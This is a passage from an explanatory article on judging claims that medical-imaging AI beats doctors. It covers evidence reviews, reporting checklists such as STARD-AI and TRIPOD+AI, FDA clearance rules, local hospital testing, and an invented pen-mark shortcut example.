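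Researchers also have to say what they mean by "better". If a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and doctors have 85% and 93%, neither is clearly superior. Among 1,000 people, 7 of whom have cancer, the model would find 0.35 more cancers and raise about 30 more false alarms, or roughly 85 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. Whether that is worth it depends on how harmful the extra tests are. A clear claim of superiority would require higher sensitivity with no meaningful loss of specificity, or the reverse. Researchers should decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable.

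The next step after the reader study is a test on new patients. In a silent trial, the software analyses images as they arrive but staff don't see the results, so it can't harm anyone. This is a good way to find out whether the model depends on cues that doctors add later. But because nobody acts on the results, a silent trial has the same verification bias as a study of stored images. A randomised trial in which doctors can act on them reduces that bias and can also measure whether patients benefit. Such evidence is still scarce. In comments to the US Food and Drug Administration, the Radiological Society of North America wrote that prospective trials of AI devices "remain relatively lacking".

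### What reviews of the evidence have found

In a 2019 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Liu, Faes and colleagues examined 82 studies of AI for medical images. Only 14 compared a model with health professionals on the same external sample. In those 14, pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for the models and 86.4% for the professionals, and pooled specificity was 92.5% for the models and 90.5% for the professionals. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, so the best evidence then available suggested that the models and professionals performed about equally well.

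The following year, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues published *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* in *The BMJ*. They found 81 non-randomised studies that compared a model with doctors. Nine were prospective, and six of those took place in a real clinic. The median study compared its model with four experts. The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias, but the abstracts of 61 of the 81 stated that AI performed at least as well as the doctors.

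The models have improved enormously since those findings, but later reviews suggest that study design has improved much less. These reviews cover medical prediction models in general, not only comparisons with doctors. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviews consistently rated most studies of AI prediction models at high risk of bias, commonly because of small samples, badly handled missing data and a failure to deal with overfitting. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* reports a mean quality score of about 5.6 out of 10 on one checklist, with the items on validation often incomplete. *From bedside to bench* says external validation is still relatively rare.

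### What the reporting standards ask for

Researchers have written several checklists to improve these studies. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds or changes 18 items in an older standard for studies of diagnostic tests, based on consultation with more than 240 people.

*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers much of what a reader needs to judge a claim of superiority. Authors should report whether the patients were consecutive, whether they chose the threshold in advance, how they set the sample size, and how any external data differed from the training data. But they need to describe an analysis of errors or bias only "if undertaken", so a team that never looked for a shortcut can comply fully. One team that filled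 in the checklist for a model based on sound recordings left the rows on sample size and bias blank.

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) cover prediction models more broadly in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which has 27 main items. They ask researchers to report performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups, and any differences between the development and test data. They also ask researchers to describe the treatments patients had received and how the study handled them. A careful description of treatments in a chest X-ray dataset would have to include the chest drains.

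Collins and colleagues say that their TRIPOD+AI checklist covers how to report a study and does not prescribe how to develop or test a model. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* therefore overstates what TRIPOD+AI does when it credits guidelines of this kind with making external validation mandatory.

PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a study's results are trustworthy. It has 16 questions about how the developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. Two of them apply directly to pen marks: whether the researchers assessed the predictors without knowing the diagnosis, and whether the predictors would be available when doctors use the model. Ink that a pathologist adds after finding cancer fails both. But a reviewer might easily treat the whole image as the predictor, note that the scan is available, and answer yes. To find the shortcut, the reviewer has to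 ask the questions about everything visible in the image.

### What the US regulator requires

Most of the AI software discussed here would be a medical device under US law. Developers commonly apply for 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2025 the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Developers don't have to show that their software outperforms doctors to get this clearance, so it isn't evidence that the software does.

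The binding rules do require some subgroup testing. eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* covers software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion on a scan or X-ray looks cancerous but leaves the diagnosis to them. The developer has to summarise its performance tests, with results "stratified by relevant confounders" (FindLaw's copy of the rule, § 21.892.2060). The examples given are lesion and organ characteristics, disease stage and imaging equipment. Separating results by equipment could expose a model that relies on a particular scanner. Ink and treatment devices aren't among the examples, so someone would have to recognise them as relevant.

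A similar rule, eCFR's *§ 864.3750 Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, covers programs that help pathologists read whole-slide images. According to Homeyer and colleagues, the FDA expects developers to test these programs on several scanners and at several sites, include challenging specimens, and report results for relevant subgroups separately. They add that neither US nor European rules clearly specify how to meet such requirements or how to check that a developer has met them.

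In October 2025, the company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from this review under certain conditions. It argued, among other things, that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective. The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026, replying that the true diagnosis is often unknown when a doctor sees the software's answer. In breast screening, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether an alarm was correct. The same reasoning applies to shortcuts, since a doctor who sees one plausible alarm at a time can't tell whether a tumour or a scale bar triggered it.

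The FDA also said that, for one type of product, it had initially put on hold every application it cleared over several years, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those developers already had a similar product on the market, so experience did not guarantee a sound test. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the agency doubted whether monitoring products after release could replace the review.

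More detailed advice is still unfinished. The FDA published draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is one of the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. In August 2026, the agency issued a discussion paper on generative AI, which includes vision-language models (FDA, 2026). It proposes testing such products in two stages, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Developers would first run benchmarks of knowledge and safety, then confirm the results in realistic clinical conditions, using anything from stored patient data to a randomised trial. The discussion paper doesn't commit the FDA to this approach.

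The rules don't guarantee that a product has passed a good external test. Homeyer and colleagues noted in 2022 that developers had tested many FDA-authorised devices at only a few sites, and *Advancing healthcare AI governance* says that many approved devices lack external validation. Neither gives a current count, so it's unclear how much this has changed with the recent wave of clearances.

### Should hospitals test the software themselves?

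Some researchers think external validation gets too much attention. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls for each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it, and to keep checking it afterwards. A model that worked at five hospitals can still fail at a sixth. Scanners, patients and treatments also change, so a validation study gives only what *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* calls a "snapshot" of performance.

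Defenders of external validation accept much of this. *From bedside to bench* argues that external validation is essential for any tool intended for use beyond the place that developed it, but that researchers must repeat it and no tool is ever "fully validated". Collins and colleagues likewise say there is no such thing as a validated prediction model. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes the middle position that the evidence should match the intended use. A hospital that wants a tool only for itself could rely on local tests followed by a silent trial, whereas a company that sells to many hospitals needs results from many.

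A hospital deciding whether to switch on a program has good reason to test it locally first. When NHS researchers ran Google's breast screening system on new local cases, they found that they had to reset its threshold. But a local test can't show that AI outperforms doctors in general, and few hospitals have enough patients for a precise test. A hospital that screens 10,000 people a year would see about 70 cancers, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 7 percentage points. Only three or four of those cancers would be in a group that makes up 5% of its patients.

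Local testing can miss the same shortcuts as external validation. If a hospital tests the pen-mark model on its own archive, and its pathologists marked most of the cancers, the model will pass. A silent trial on new slides would catch the problem if the laboratory scanned the slides before anyone marked them. Hospitals could also publish their local results in a common format. Together, these results would amount to a large external validation with separate figures for each site, which would help settle both the local question and the general one.

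### A checklist for the pen-mark model

The table applies these requirements to the invented pen-mark model.

| Requirement | Result for the pen-mark model |
|---|---|
| Model and threshold fixed in advance | Passes |
| Independent reference standard | Passes, because the slides really do show cancer |
| Consecutive patients | Passes, and the ink is still there |
| External test at hospitals with the same marking habits | Passes, with 88% of cancers found |
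| Separate results for each hospital | Fails only if some hospitals mark their slides differently |
| Predictors available when doctors use the model | Fails, if a reviewer thinks to ask about ink |
| Unmarked cancers reported separately | Fails, with 70% found |
| Marked benign slides reported separately | Fails, with every one flagged as cancer |
| Silent trial on slides scanned before marking | Fails, with 70% of cancers found |
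| Randomised trial against the pathologist, on unmarked slides | Would find fewer cancers than the pathologist |

The developers could have discovered the problem in their original test set just by recording which slides had ink on them. On the 200 unmarked cancers in that set, the 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity runs from about 64% to 76%, entirely below the pathologist's 80%.
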